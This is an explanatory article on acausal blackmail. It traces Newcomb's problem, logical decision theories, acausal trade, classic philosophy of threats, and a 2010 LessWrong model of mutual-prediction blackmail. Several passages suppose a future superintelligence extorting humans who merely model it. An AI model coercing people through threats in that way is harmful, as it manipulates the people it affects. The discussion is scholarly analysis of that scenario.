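# Acausal Blackmail by Distant Superintelligences and the Advice Not to Model It in Detail

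## How one agent could influence another without any contact

Acausal blackmail, an idea from decision theory (the study of how a rational agent should choose), is a threat from an agent that has no causal contact with its target. The blackmailer cannot send a demand, because it may lie in the future, too far away for any signal to pass, or only in another possible world. If the threat works, it works because the target predicts what the blackmailer would do. In the best-known instance, in July 2010, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, argued that a future artificial intelligence might make such a threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, replied that such a mind could gain a motive to follow through only if someone thought about it in sufficient detail. The questions of whether a mind can threaten a person it will never meet, or threaten anyone before it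 exists, and whether it matters if the person thinks about it, grew out of older puzzles about prediction that did not involve threats.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the most famous of these puzzles, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already studied her and has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected her to take that box alone. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) uses a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

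People who take one box nearly always find the million in it. If the predictor is 99% accurate, they average $990,000, while people who take both boxes average $11,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT) therefore favors taking one box, since it is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. The opposing argument is that the predictor has already finished its work, so nothing the agent does now can alter the probability p that the opaque box is full. Taking that box alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so she should take both. Causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act with the best causal consequences, leads to this answer.

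The predictor need not be uncanny for the two arguments to conflict. With these amounts, any accuracy above 50.05% gives one-boxers the higher average.

According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 39% of the philosophers who answered favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. Among the 48 decision theorists in the sample, the split was 73% to 21%. Two-boxers usually reply to the complaint that they end up poor by saying that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasoning, and that this is a fair test, while paying people for holding a particular theory would be unfair.

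Neal (2026), who defends CDT in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks that two-boxing is right whenever the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns. But he argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts, and the participant could not then tell whether she was the original or the simulation. Since she might be the simulation, her choice might cause the box to be full, so even CDT favours taking one box. On Neal's view, a very accurate prediction of a person is close to a second instance of that person. David Lewis drew a similar connection in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), where his model case of prediction was to build a replica of the chooser, place it in a replica of the predicament and watch what it does.

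### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The LessWrong wiki page on the 2010 episode uses these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $10 each | Agent gets nothing, other gets $15 |
| Agent defects | Agent gets $15, other gets nothing | $1 each |

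Now suppose that the other player is an exact copy of the agent, facing the same choice in a separate room. A CDT agent reasons that her move cannot affect the copy's. If the copy cooperates with probability q, then cooperating is worth 10q dollars and defecting is worth 15q + (1 − q), or 1 + 14q. Defecting is therefore worth 1 + 4q dollars more, whatever q is. So she defects, the copy reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1.

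Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) that this calculation mistakenly holds the copy's move fixed while varying the agent's own. Only two of the table's four cells can occur, because identical procedures given identical inputs produce identical outputs, so the real choice is between $10 each and $1 each. Many decision theorists accept this description of the case and still regard defection as rational. However, CDT agents would not always want to remain CDT agents. A CDT agent who could rewrite herself to cooperate before the copying would do so, since this would cause both players to cooperate. She would decline the same offer after the copying. Fixing a future response in this way is called precommitment, and it recurs throughout the literature on threats.

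The same reasoning applies when the opponent is an imperfect copy of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an opponent who makes the same move as the agent 90% of the time. With the payoffs above, cooperating earns $9 on average and defecting earns $2.40. Cooperating earns more on average as long as the chance of a match is above 62.5%.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the link between two systems that compute the same function, so that the behaviour of both depends on what that function yields. They give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be confident that the other shows the same number, although no signal has passed between them. A coincidental similarity does not create this link. If both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris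 would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo. The philosopher John Leslie had described the same link earlier. Leslie (1991) imagined an exact double in the other half of the universe, who must throw a stone if he does, and coined the word "quasi-causing" for his influence over the double's throw. He insisted that this was not true causation, but said it was just as good for getting things done.

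### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Several theories, collectively called logical decision theories, build this link into the definition of a good choice. An agent who follows one of them evaluates her choice as the output of a procedure that others may share or predict. Under all three theories below, the agent cooperates with the copy and takes only one box in Newcomb's problem.

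Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory (TDT) and set it out at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). A TDT agent decides as if she were determining the output of the abstract computation she implements, wherever that computation runs, including inside a predictor. But she first updates on what she has observed, and considers only the situation she is now in.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai described the agent as a program that chooses what to return for a given input, knowing that every other program that calls it, or calls something logically equivalent to it, will receive the same answer. In the later form of UDT, the agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. It picks the policy that looks best according to the beliefs it held before observing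 anything.

That last feature is what "updateless" means, and a case called counterfactual mugging illustrates its effect. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. An agent who sees heads and updates on it has nothing to gain by paying. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. The UDT agent therefore pays even after seeing heads, whereas a TDT agent refuses, as LessWrong's *timeless decision theory* acknowledges.

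The same feature lets an updateless agent make credible threats that a CDT agent cannot. LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* gives the example of a woman who warns a neighbour that she will hunt him down and beat him if he steals from her. He steals something small. On CDT she should let it go, because revenge takes effort and cannot undo the theft. On UDT she may have good reason to follow through, provided that people seldom steal from someone with that policy, so that she rarely has to take revenge.

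Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT) in a 2017 paper as a more general successor to TDT. An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output of that function would yield the best outcome. The theory is compatible with either updating or not updating on observations. Yudkowsky and Soares also apply it to blackmail, but those results belong to a later stage of the debate. They concede one substantial gap in the theory. An FDT agent has to consider what would follow if a function returned an output that it logically cannot return, and they had no satisfactory general method for reasoning about that.

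### Acausal trade

Agents can cooperate without contact even if they are not exact copies of each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes two programs of a type called FairBot that play a prisoner's dilemma on separate computers in separate rooms. Each prints "cooperate" once it finds a proof that the other will cooperate with it. Neither program has any causal effect on the other, but their choices are linked by what each can prove about its opponent, so it is logically impossible for one to cooperate while the other defects.

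Acausal trade extends this to agents who want different things. Without communicating, each does something the other values because it predicts that the other will do the same. LessWrong's *acausal trade* gives the example of two agents, one that mainly values time and one that mainly values space. Either may find itself in a universe rich in the resource it cares little about. If each gives up that resource to serve the other's goal, because the other would do the same, both can expect to achieve more than they would alone. The agents might be in regions of space that light can never travel between. One might also live in the other's future, which is the case that matters most for blackmail.

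For such a trade to make sense, each party needs to know a good deal about the other:

- It must assign some probability to the existence of a suitable partner. Someone may simply tell it that the partner exists, or it may reason its way there, as a person can infer that there are strangers with similar goals and constraints.
- It must know what the partner values, and each side must have the power to do something that the other would find worthwhile.
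- It must be able to predict the partner's choice, including any plan to back out at the last moment.
- It must have grounds for thinking that the partner can predict its own choice equally well, and will cooperate only if it does.

The first of these can be a matter of degree. Suppose a favour takes one unit of value from the giver and gives ten to the receiver. The favour is then worth doing if there is a better than one in ten chance that a partner exists who returns favours only to those who do them. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) studied bargains of this general type among agents in causally disconnected parts of a large universe, and found in several simple models that the gains from trade shrink as belief in the other agent falls.

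The last two requirements are harder to meet. Yudkowsky observed in 2014 that each player would ideally like the other to believe in its cooperation while it quietly defects, and that ruling this out takes very strong knowledge of the other player. The usual answer to this problem is that a capable partner would foresee the defection and withhold its own cooperation, but this works only if the partner has that knowledge. Two programs that can read each other's code may have it, but it is much less clear that a human could have it about a superintelligence.

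### Alice and Bob

The LessWrong wiki page turns the trade into a threat in an example with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob exists, and the two have common knowledge of each other's source code. Bob is programmed to do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. Alice is certain that Bob will exist, and she knows from his code how he will act before he exists. She seems to have a reason to leave the money, although nobody has asked her for it.

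The first half of Bob's program is an offer and the second half is a threat. An offer proposes to leave someone better off than they would have been without it, and a threat proposes to leave them worse off unless they comply. Only the threat is blackmail. Whether it works depends on the decision theory Bob follows.

Suppose first that Bob follows CDT. By the time he exists, Alice has either left the money or kept it, and he cannot change that. Punishing her would use up resources and gain him nothing, so he would not do it. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money. Bob might wish he could have committed to punishing her before she decided, but he did not exist then.

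A Bob who follows TDT or UDT can reason differently. Alice predicts him by working through his code, so she in effect runs a copy of his decision procedure in her head. The copy yields the same policy as the original, just as the two calculators give the same answer to a sum. If that policy is to punish non-payment, Alice foresees the punishment. If this persuades her to pay, Bob gets the money without having to punish anyone. His choice has then influenced an event in his own past, in the same way that an agent can "choose" her copy's move in the prisoner's dilemma. This works only if Alice can model Bob accurately. Otherwise her decision would not depend on his policy, and he would have no more reason to punish her than the CDT Bob has.

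According to the wiki page, the later agent can only "seemingly" blackmail the earlier one. The reasoning above assumes that Bob chooses a policy and Alice responds to it by paying. But Bob also has her source code. If it shows that she will leave no money no matter what she foresees, a policy of punishing her would use up his resources and gain him nothing. If he judges policies by their results, he would have no reason to adopt it.

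## Ignoring threats in philosophy and game theory before 2010

Alice can protect herself from Bob by being someone who will not pay, as long as he can see this. Economists and philosophers had studied this defence for decades before anyone applied it to agents with no contact. They had also studied a second defence, making sure that the threat never reaches her. The economist Thomas Schelling mentioned both in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he wrote that protection against extortion depends on "refusal, unavailability, or inability, to negotiate".

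### Why a threat has to reach its target

Some threats only describe what the speaker would want to do anyway. A shopkeeper who says he will cut his prices if a rival does may be reporting his own incentives. Schelling was more interested in threats that the threatener would rather not carry out. One of his examples is a driver who threatens to hit another car unless it gives way. He does not want a collision, even if the other driver refuses. But he has good reason to commit himself to carrying out the threat, because a driver who believes him will yield and there will be no collision.

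The more certain a threatener is to follow through if the target refuses, the less often it should therefore have to. It can also threaten enormous harm at no extra burden to itself, as long as the target believes the threat. Schelling remarked that atomic destruction would be a superfluous penalty for minor offences, but too large only if people found it too awful to be real and ignored it.

The hard part is convincing the target that the commitment is real. Schelling illustrated how someone might do this with a man who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The man makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so he would rather walk away, and a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller doesn't know about the bet, it restricts the buyer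 without putting any pressure on the seller.

A threatener must communicate both what he will do and that he has committed himself to doing it, so a target may be able to prevent a threat by making herself unreachable. Schelling pointed out that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home, and that a kidnapper can expect no ransom if he cannot reach the victim's friends or relatives. He suggested, as a perhaps impractical idea, a law that would confine all the friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred, so that none of them could receive the demand. Cutting off communication may deter a threat even when the target is obviously doing it for that reason.

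The essay became the second chapter of Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. A LessWrong post about the book, *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, uses a story about two parachutists to illustrate the advantage of being unreachable. The two land far apart and have to meet. One deliberately breaks his radio so that it can transmit but not receive. The other cannot argue with him about where to meet, and spends two days climbing to the hill where he is sitting.

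Being unavailable shuts out good proposals along with bad ones. A secret ballot, for example, protects voters who fear coercion, but it also makes it harder for voters to sell their votes.

For the defence to work, the target must also be unreachable, or visibly stubborn, before the threatener commits himself. Being out of town when the messenger arrives does not help her if the threatener can no longer withdraw the threat. Even genuine ignorance or disbelief, which Schelling thought might be the best defence, leaves both sides worse off if the threatener fails to notice it and commits anyway. Once a threat has failed, both parties would like to call it off, because it can no longer deter anything and the commitment is the only remaining reason to carry it out.

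### Threats, offers and the baseline

A target who wants to reject threats but still consider offers needs some way to tell them apart. The distinction depends on the baseline, which is what would have happened without the proposal. In *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick took this to be the normal and expected course of events. If a gunman tells a passer-by that he will shoot her unless she hands over her money, his proposal is a threat, because without him she could have kept the money and walked on unharmed. Most philosophical work on coercion since then has compared the target's situation with a baseline of this kind, according to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*.

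The word "expected" can refer to what someone would predict or to what morality requires. Nozick illustrates the difference with a slave whose owner regularly beats him. The owner proposes to spare him the next beating if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what would otherwise happen, since the slave can now avoid a beating, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave, since he has no right to beat or own the man. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one that the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer a life without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

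Critics have doubted that the recipient's preferences should settle the matter. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected to relying on the normal course of events at all. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) explains his objection with the example of a merchant who raises his prices. The merchant leaves his customers worse off than they were, but he is only making them a poorer offer.

If an agent plans to refuse every threat and consider every offer, her choice of baseline determines what she does. If her baseline is what she would predict, the slave owner's threat counts as an offer because of his record of cruelty. The moral baseline avoids this result, but it requires deciding what the two parties owe each other. The same difficulty arose after 2010, when several people tried to define blackmail precisely enough to build its refusal into a decision theory.

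### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit instead distinguished threats from warnings by how carrying them out would affect the speaker. Suppose one person says he will do X unless another does Y. Parfit calls this a warning if X would be worse for the other person but not for the speaker, and a threat if it would be worse for both. A reputation for ignoring threats might prevent them, but a reputation for ignoring warnings is of little use, because the speaker loses nothing by carrying them out.

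Parfit then imagined a world of people who are transparent, meaning that they cannot deceive each other about their dispositions, and who never do anything they believe will be worse for themselves. A person there could profit by making himself a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats even at a loss. Everyone would see the change and believe his threats. He could demand the largest share of any joint gain by threatening not to cooperate, or enslave other people by threatening mutual destruction.

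Parfit's answer to threat-fulfillers is to become a threat-ignorer, who always ignores threats even when she knows that this will be worse for her. The threat-fulfiller can see her disposition, so he knows that if he threatened her, she would refuse, and he would then carry out the threat and end up worse off. He acts against his own interest only when carrying out threats, not when making them, so he does not threaten her.

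Parfit concluded that in this world it would probably be best for each person to become a "trustworthy threat-ignorer", who keeps her promises even when doing so is worse for her, and who ignores threats. Being trustworthy would let her join agreements that benefit everyone involved, and ignoring threats would keep her from being enslaved. The later advice to accept acausal trades and ignore acausal blackmail calls for much the same two dispositions.

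Parfit did not think that this made it rational to ignore a threat. He described two transparent people on a desert island, one of whom becomes a threat-fulfiller and enslaves the other by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. The slave frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, which requires him to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. (This works only because his master had not threatened to ignore any such change. The question of who commits first later became a subject of study.) One day the former master forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and both die.

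Parfit thought it was rational for the man to acquire the disposition, because it was almost certain to end his slavery and carried only a small risk. But he thought refusing to hand over the coconut was still irrational, since the man knew that this would be disastrous for him and better for no one. The belief that ignoring threats is rational was useful to the man, but that does not make it true. Parfit observed that if some false theory told people to make themselves believe that the Earth is flat, this would not support the belief. His position resembles that of the CDT agent who would rewrite herself to cooperate with a copy, but only before the copy is made.

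### Keeping assurances and carrying out threats

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to connect a useful commitment more closely to the acts it requires. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with a story about two farmers, adapted from David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready a week before his neighbour's, and both would do better to harvest together. The neighbour will help first only if he expects help in return. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will have nothing to gain from helping the following week. He is a poor deceiver, and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. If he chooses each act by its future consequences, he cannot sincerely assure his neighbour that he will return the help, and both men harvest alone.

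Gauthier proposed evaluating the whole course of action. When the second week comes, the farmer should compare keeping his word with never having given it. He is better off receiving help and returning it than harvesting alone, so he has reason to return it.

Gauthier applied the same reasoning to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which has much in common with Newcomb's problem. A wealthy scholar will give someone a million dollars at midnight if he believes she sincerely intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning, which would make her miserably ill for a day. By the morning she either has the money or does not, and drinking can only hurt her. Kavka thought it could not be rational to drink. Gauthier thought it was, because she would rather be ill for a day with the million than well without it.

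Threats come out differently. In a second story the farmers share the upkeep of a lane. The neighbour, who lives further along it, proposes to stop contributing, on the reasoning that the first farmer needs the lane and will maintain it anyway. The first farmer threatens to stop as well. If the neighbour believes him and gives in, all is well. But suppose that the neighbour ignores the threat. The same test that told the farmer to keep his assurance now tells him to drop his threat:

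| | Assurance about the harvest | Threat about the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Situation when the farmer has to act | The neighbour has helped him | The neighbour has stopped contributing |
| Result if he does as he said | Both harvests get done jointly | Nobody maintains the lane |
| Result if he had said nothing | He harvests alone | He maintains the lane alone |
| Which result he prefers | Doing as he said | Having said nothing |

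The farmer has to honour an assurance only if it has worked, but has to carry out a threat only if it has failed. Gauthier had defended nuclear deterrence by arguing that if it was rational to issue a threat, given the odds at the time, it was also rational to carry it out. He withdrew this argument in 1994, reasoning that someone whose threat fails learns that making it was a mistake, however good the odds had looked, and would be ignoring this if he carried it out. Gauthier's earlier position is close to what decision theorists later called updateless.

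The revised test can leave an agent worse off, as Gauthier showed with a version of the harvest story that involves chance. Suppose that if the farmer returns his neighbour's help, he has an 80% chance of ending up with 8 units of benefit and a 20% chance of ending up with 0. Without any help he gets 5. Always returning the help is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 to him on average, so he would like to assure his neighbour that he will. But if he is unlucky, the test releases him from the assurance, since 0 is less than 5. The neighbour gets 10 if both help, 0 if only he helps, and 9 if he stays at home. He can foresee that the assurance will hold only 80% of the time, which makes helping worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to him on average, so he stays at home.

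To avoid this loss, Gauthier allowed agents to commit themselves to general policies. The farmer then asks whether he is better off than if he had never adopted the policy, and one unlucky year need not change the answer. This also makes some threats rational again. If a firm gains overall from a policy of retaliating against price-cutting competitors, it is rational for the firm to retaliate even when it loses money on that occasion. Gauthier made an exception for "apocalyptic" threats, because carrying one out would be utterly disastrous for the threatener and would outweigh everything he had gained from the policy. He also conjectured that a policy of making threats may be rational only where other people are not fully rational, since the rational response to it might be a policy of resisting threats.

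Gauthier's test comes close to deriving the later advice, to accept trades and refuse blackmail, from one principle. However, it applies to the person making the threat, and only indirectly to the target. The target can safely ignore a one-off threat from someone who reasons as Gauthier recommends, because he will not follow through. She cannot assume the same of someone who has a profitable policy of making threats, or who reasons differently.

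Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replied with a new version of the island case. Gauthier had come to hold that an agent need not stick to a disposition once she knows that it has made her life go worse, which would allow the threat-ignorer to give up the coconut. In Parfit's new version, the disposition had already saved the man's life once, so it had made his life go better on balance, and Gauthier's view again implied that he should refuse and die. Parfit then added that a rescue party had just landed on the beach, so the man would soon be free if he handed over the coconut. Parfit granted that being true to a commitment has some appeal in the case of promises, but he could see no reason to die for a disposition merely because it had once been useful.

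In another of Parfit's examples, which he named after Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who can see that threats are now pointless, soon leaves. Taking the drug was rational, but while it lasts, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit understood Gauthier's view to imply that burning them would also be rational, because the act results from an advantageous disposition, and he found that hard to believe.

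Parfit says the two theories agree about which dispositions a person should try to acquire, and disagree only about whether it is rational to act on them. For someone deciding how to deal with threats, the disagreement matters only if she is threatened despite her disposition. This could happen through a lapse of memory, as on the island, or because the threatener could not tell what her disposition was.

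### Agents with no message, history or visible dispositions

A distant superintelligence would lack most of what these threateners rely on. It cannot show a target that it has committed itself to carrying out a threat, and it cannot send her a message, which on Schelling's account should protect her. Acausal blackmail overcomes these obstacles only if her own reasoning about the blackmailer takes the place of the message. She might then be able to block the threat by not reasoning about the blackmailer, but Schelling's point about timing would still apply. Her refusal protects her only if the blackmailer's policy depends on whether she reasons about it.

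The two parties also have no past dealings. Schelling's threatener can stake his reputation on a threat, or carry out a series of small threats to show that he means the larger ones. Gauthier's firm can recover the cost of a failed threat from its other dealings. A target who cannot observe anything a distant agent has done has no track record by which to judge its threats. Nozick's baseline is also hard to apply, because two parties who will never meet would presumably have no dealings in the normal course of events.

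The lack of visible dispositions is a more serious gap. Parfit's threat-ignorer is safe because the threat-fulfiller can see her disposition, and she had reason to fear him only because she could see his. Even Gauthier's farmers can judge each other's sincerity fairly well, and Alice and Bob can do better because each knows the other's source code. A human cannot inspect a distant mind or show it her own, although such a mind might be able to predict her. Any argument that acausal blackmail could work, or that a policy of ignoring it would deter the blackmailer, therefore has to explain how each party could predict the other well enough.

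## A model of blackmail between agents that predict each other, March 2010

If two agents have each other's source code, each can predict the other by running the other's code. Yudkowsky built a model of blackmail on this assumption and presented it at a decision theory workshop at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the research organisation he had co-founded. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong published a second-hand account of the model, *The Blackmail Equation*, on LessWrong in March 2010. He took responsibility for any errors and corrected several after readers objected. Another participant admitted leaving the workshop more confused than before.

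### The baron and the countess

Baron Chastity has had an affair with the Countess of Rectitude, and he can threaten to reveal it unless she gives him money. Exposure would hurt him as much as her. Armstrong gives these payoffs, with the baron's first in each pair:

| | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals the affair | (−90, −110) | (−100, −100) |
| Baron stays silent | (10, −10) | (0, 0) |

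Exposure takes 100 units of utility from each of them, and a payment moves 10 units from her to him.

The countess can only pay or not pay. The baron acts after her, so he can choose a tactic, which is a rule that fixes his response to either choice. To pick the best tactic he has to predict her, but she is also trying to predict him, so it seems that neither could ever finish. The baron gets around this by assuming, for each tactic he considers, that the countess would know he was following it, and then working out her best reply.

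| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she does not pay | Her best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Stay silent | Not pay | (0, 0) |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Not pay | (−100, −100) |
| Not-a-word | Stay silent | Stay silent | Not pay | (0, 0) |
| Blackmail | Stay silent | Reveal | Pay | (10, −10) |

If the baron uses anti-blackmail, she ends up with −110 if she pays and 0 if she doesn't, so she doesn't pay. If he is a blabbermouth, he exposes her whatever she does, and paying him would only add 10 to her losses. If he stays silent whatever she does, she again has no reason to pay. Blackmail is the only tactic that makes paying worthwhile for her, because she ends up with −10 if she pays and −100 if she doesn't. It is therefore the only tactic that earns the baron anything, so he adopts it and she pays.

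Because she pays, the baron never has to reveal the affair, so it doesn't matter how much revealing it would have hurt him. Armstrong says the baron could also threaten to burn down his own palace, or to turn on an unfriendly AI, and the outcome would be the same. Schelling had noticed this feature of threats in the 1950s.

This result depends on the baron being certain that the countess will pay. The following extension to a baron who is unsure is not in Armstrong's post. Suppose that she pays with probability q when he threatens her, and that he always follows through if she refuses. The threat is then worth 10q − 100(1 − q) to him on average, while staying silent is worth 0, so he gains by threatening only if q exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. If he were 80% sure of her, he would lose 12 units on average by threatening. The more he would lose by following through, the more confident he must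 be. If he would lose 1,000 units instead of 100, q would have to exceed about 0.99.

The table also covers only one round. One commenter pointed out that the countess could pay and then blackmail the baron, because the secret is just as damaging to him. He could then blackmail her again. If both foresaw the money passing back and forth indefinitely, they could also see that they would gain nothing and waste time.

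### The two programs

Armstrong admitted in the comments that he had only a sloppy understanding of when the model applied, and he added two short programs to make it more precise. Each takes the other party's source code as an input. The baron's program works as follows:

1. Check from the countess's code that she would accept the baron's behaviour as a fixed fact.
2. For each of the four tactics, run the countess's program with that tactic as its input, and work out the baron's payoff.
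3. Choose the tactic with the highest payoff.

The countess's program also takes as an input some fact about the world, which may or may not reveal the baron's tactic:

1. If the fact reveals his tactic, accept that tactic as fixed.
2. If it does not, run the baron's program, stop as soon as it produces a tactic, and accept that tactic as fixed.
3. Work out the payoffs from paying and from not paying, given that tactic, and choose the better one.

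Suppose the countess starts with no information about the baron's tactic. She runs his program, which runs hers four times, once for each tactic. Each inner run already has a tactic as its input, so it can skip to the last step, which prevents an endless regress. The run for blackmail returns "pay" and the other three return "not pay", so the baron's program chooses blackmail. The countess takes this as settled and pays.

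In this version the baron never has to send a demand, because the countess discovers the threat by running his program, as Alice did with Bob's. The model would therefore also apply to agents with no causal contact, but only if each somehow had the other's code or could predict the other as well as the code would allow.

One commenter complained that Armstrong had assumed away most of the difficulty, since it is extremely hard to commit credibly to something one would clearly rather not do. Schelling's house buyer had to make a binding bet with a third party to make such a commitment credible. In the model, the baron's commitment is credible because the countess can read his code and see what he will do.

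Armstrong described both programs as incomplete. They predict each other correctly, but they may do badly against other opponents or never finish running. The baron's program, for example, has no instructions for a countess who fails the check in its first step.

### Superior epistemic vantage

Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". One agent has it over another if the first chooses its policy by predicting how the second would respond to each option, while the second treats that policy as a fixed fact it cannot influence. The countess must actually see the baron's policy this way, and his believing that she does is not enough.

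Two agents cannot both have this position over each other. If the baron has it over the countess, he compares his possible tactics by how she would react to each, and she takes his choice as given. For her to have it over him as well, she would need to compare her policies by how he would react, while he took her choice as given. Each would then be assuming that the other was responding to a fixed choice, when the other was still choosing between policies in the same way, so at least one of them must be wrong. Armstrong illustrates the clash with a baron who will tell everyone if the countess withholds the money or tries to stop him, and a countess who will never pay a blackmailer.

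Armstrong had originally argued that two such agents would get stuck in an infinite loop, but he withdrew this argument because it held only for some naive programs. In a footnote he called even the corrected version a "lie" because it left out complications that would be tedious to explain. For example, the countess can imagine the baron choosing something else, as long as both of them know that this will never affect her decision.

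The term is a little misleading, since the countess need not know less than the baron. In Armstrong's programs she predicts him perfectly. One commenter therefore suggested that the baron's advantage was instrumental rather than epistemic, meaning that it comes from how the two use their knowledge.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage over the player. She has to accept its rule and choose, and cannot adopt a policy such as taking both boxes if the predictor rewards one-boxers and one box if it does not.

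Armstrong also imagines a third party protecting the countess. Her brother, the Archduke of Respectability, has superior epistemic vantage over the baron and will shoot him if he adopts either the blackmail or the blabbermouth tactic, so the baron prefers to keep quiet. A commenter replied that the archduke would not need any special vantage if he could make revealing the affair unacceptable to the baron and told both the baron and the countess so. The countess would refuse to pay because she would know that the baron would not dare to follow through. If she didn't know about the warning, she would pay, the baron would have no need to reveal anything, and the archduke would have no reason to shoot him. Armstrong's archduke avoids this problem by punishing the baron for adopting the blackmail tactic, whether or not he has to carry out his threat.

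### Cooperation and extortion by the same method

In *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which Armstrong posted the same day, the baron and the countess play a prisoner's dilemma. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The baron again has superior epistemic vantage, and he can always cooperate, always defect, copy the countess's move or do the opposite. She would defect against every tactic except copying, where cooperating gives her 3 instead of 1. Copying also gives the baron 3, more than any other tactic, so he copies her and they both cooperate. Two standard game theorists would both have defected.

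Armstrong then gives each player a nuclear bomb. If either player sets one off, the result is infinitely bad for both. The baron now has 27 possible tactics, although the post mentions nine. His choice is to defect if the countess cooperates and to set off his bomb if she does anything else. She cooperates and gets nothing, while he gets 5, the most either player can get.

If the baseline is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, the baron's copying tactic is an offer because it raises the countess's payoff to 3, and his bomb tactic is a threat because it lowers her payoff to 0. Under this method, the countess takes his policy as given in both cases and chooses her best reply, so she benefits from the offer and is exploited by the threat. To accept the offer and refuse the threat, she would need a baseline as well as a list of payoffs.

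With the bomb, the baron's plan also works only if he is certain that she will give in, because any chance of an infinite loss makes threatening her worse on average than copying her.

### Whether the countess has to pay

The first version of Armstrong's post implied that the countess could not escape her inferior position. Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *The Blackmail Equation* that the workshop had reached no such conclusion, and that the model showed only that a countess designed in a particular way could be blackmailed. She might decide not to pay, whatever the baron did. If his program then ran forever or failed to produce the result he wanted, that would not really be her problem. Yudkowsky added that, as he had told the workshop, the most likely resolution was to "respond to offers, not to threats". Four months later he applied this rule to distant superintelligences.

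The payoffs support his correction. If the countess never pays, the baron gets 0 from anti-blackmail or not-a-word and −100 from blabbermouth or blackmail, so he does best by keeping quiet. She then ends up with 0 instead of −10. Another reader recognised that she has in effect become one of Parfit's threat-ignorers, and she is safe for the same reason they are.

Armstrong agreed that he had phrased the point badly but defended part of it. He argued that if the countess treats the baron's policy as fixed, she cannot decide to stop doing so, because an agent able to stop would not have been treating it as fixed. On this view, escaping blackmail depends on how an agent already reasons, and an agent that reasons like the countess in the program cannot switch later.

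A commenter then argued that a rational countess could be blackmailed only if she had a defective decision algorithm. Armstrong replied that nobody yet had an algorithm that reliably responded to offers but not to threats, so "defective" would describe every algorithm anyone could design at the time. The commenter thought the rule was easy to state for rational agents who knew all about each other, since refusing threats works best among them. He thought the hard part was combining the rule with uncertainty about the other party, which he considered a general problem for any decision theory.

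Another commenter asked what the countess should do if she were blackmailed by something that isn't rational at all, such as a "jumble of wires". Such an opponent might punish her for reasons unrelated to its own payoffs, and her firm refusal would not discourage it. The commenter also gave a mathematical reason to doubt that any program could respond ideally to every opponent. There are more ways to assign a response to every program than there are programs, so an agent cannot always improve its response to one opponent without changing its responses to others.

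The first commenter, FAWS, proposed a more selective policy. The countess would refuse to pay anyone who would leave her alone if she were certain to refuse. She would give in to agents who would blackmail her regardless, unless they had become that way to exploit this exception. Someone objected that this left her open to any ordinary blackmailer. FAWS replied that most ordinary blackmailers don't bother with people they know won't pay.

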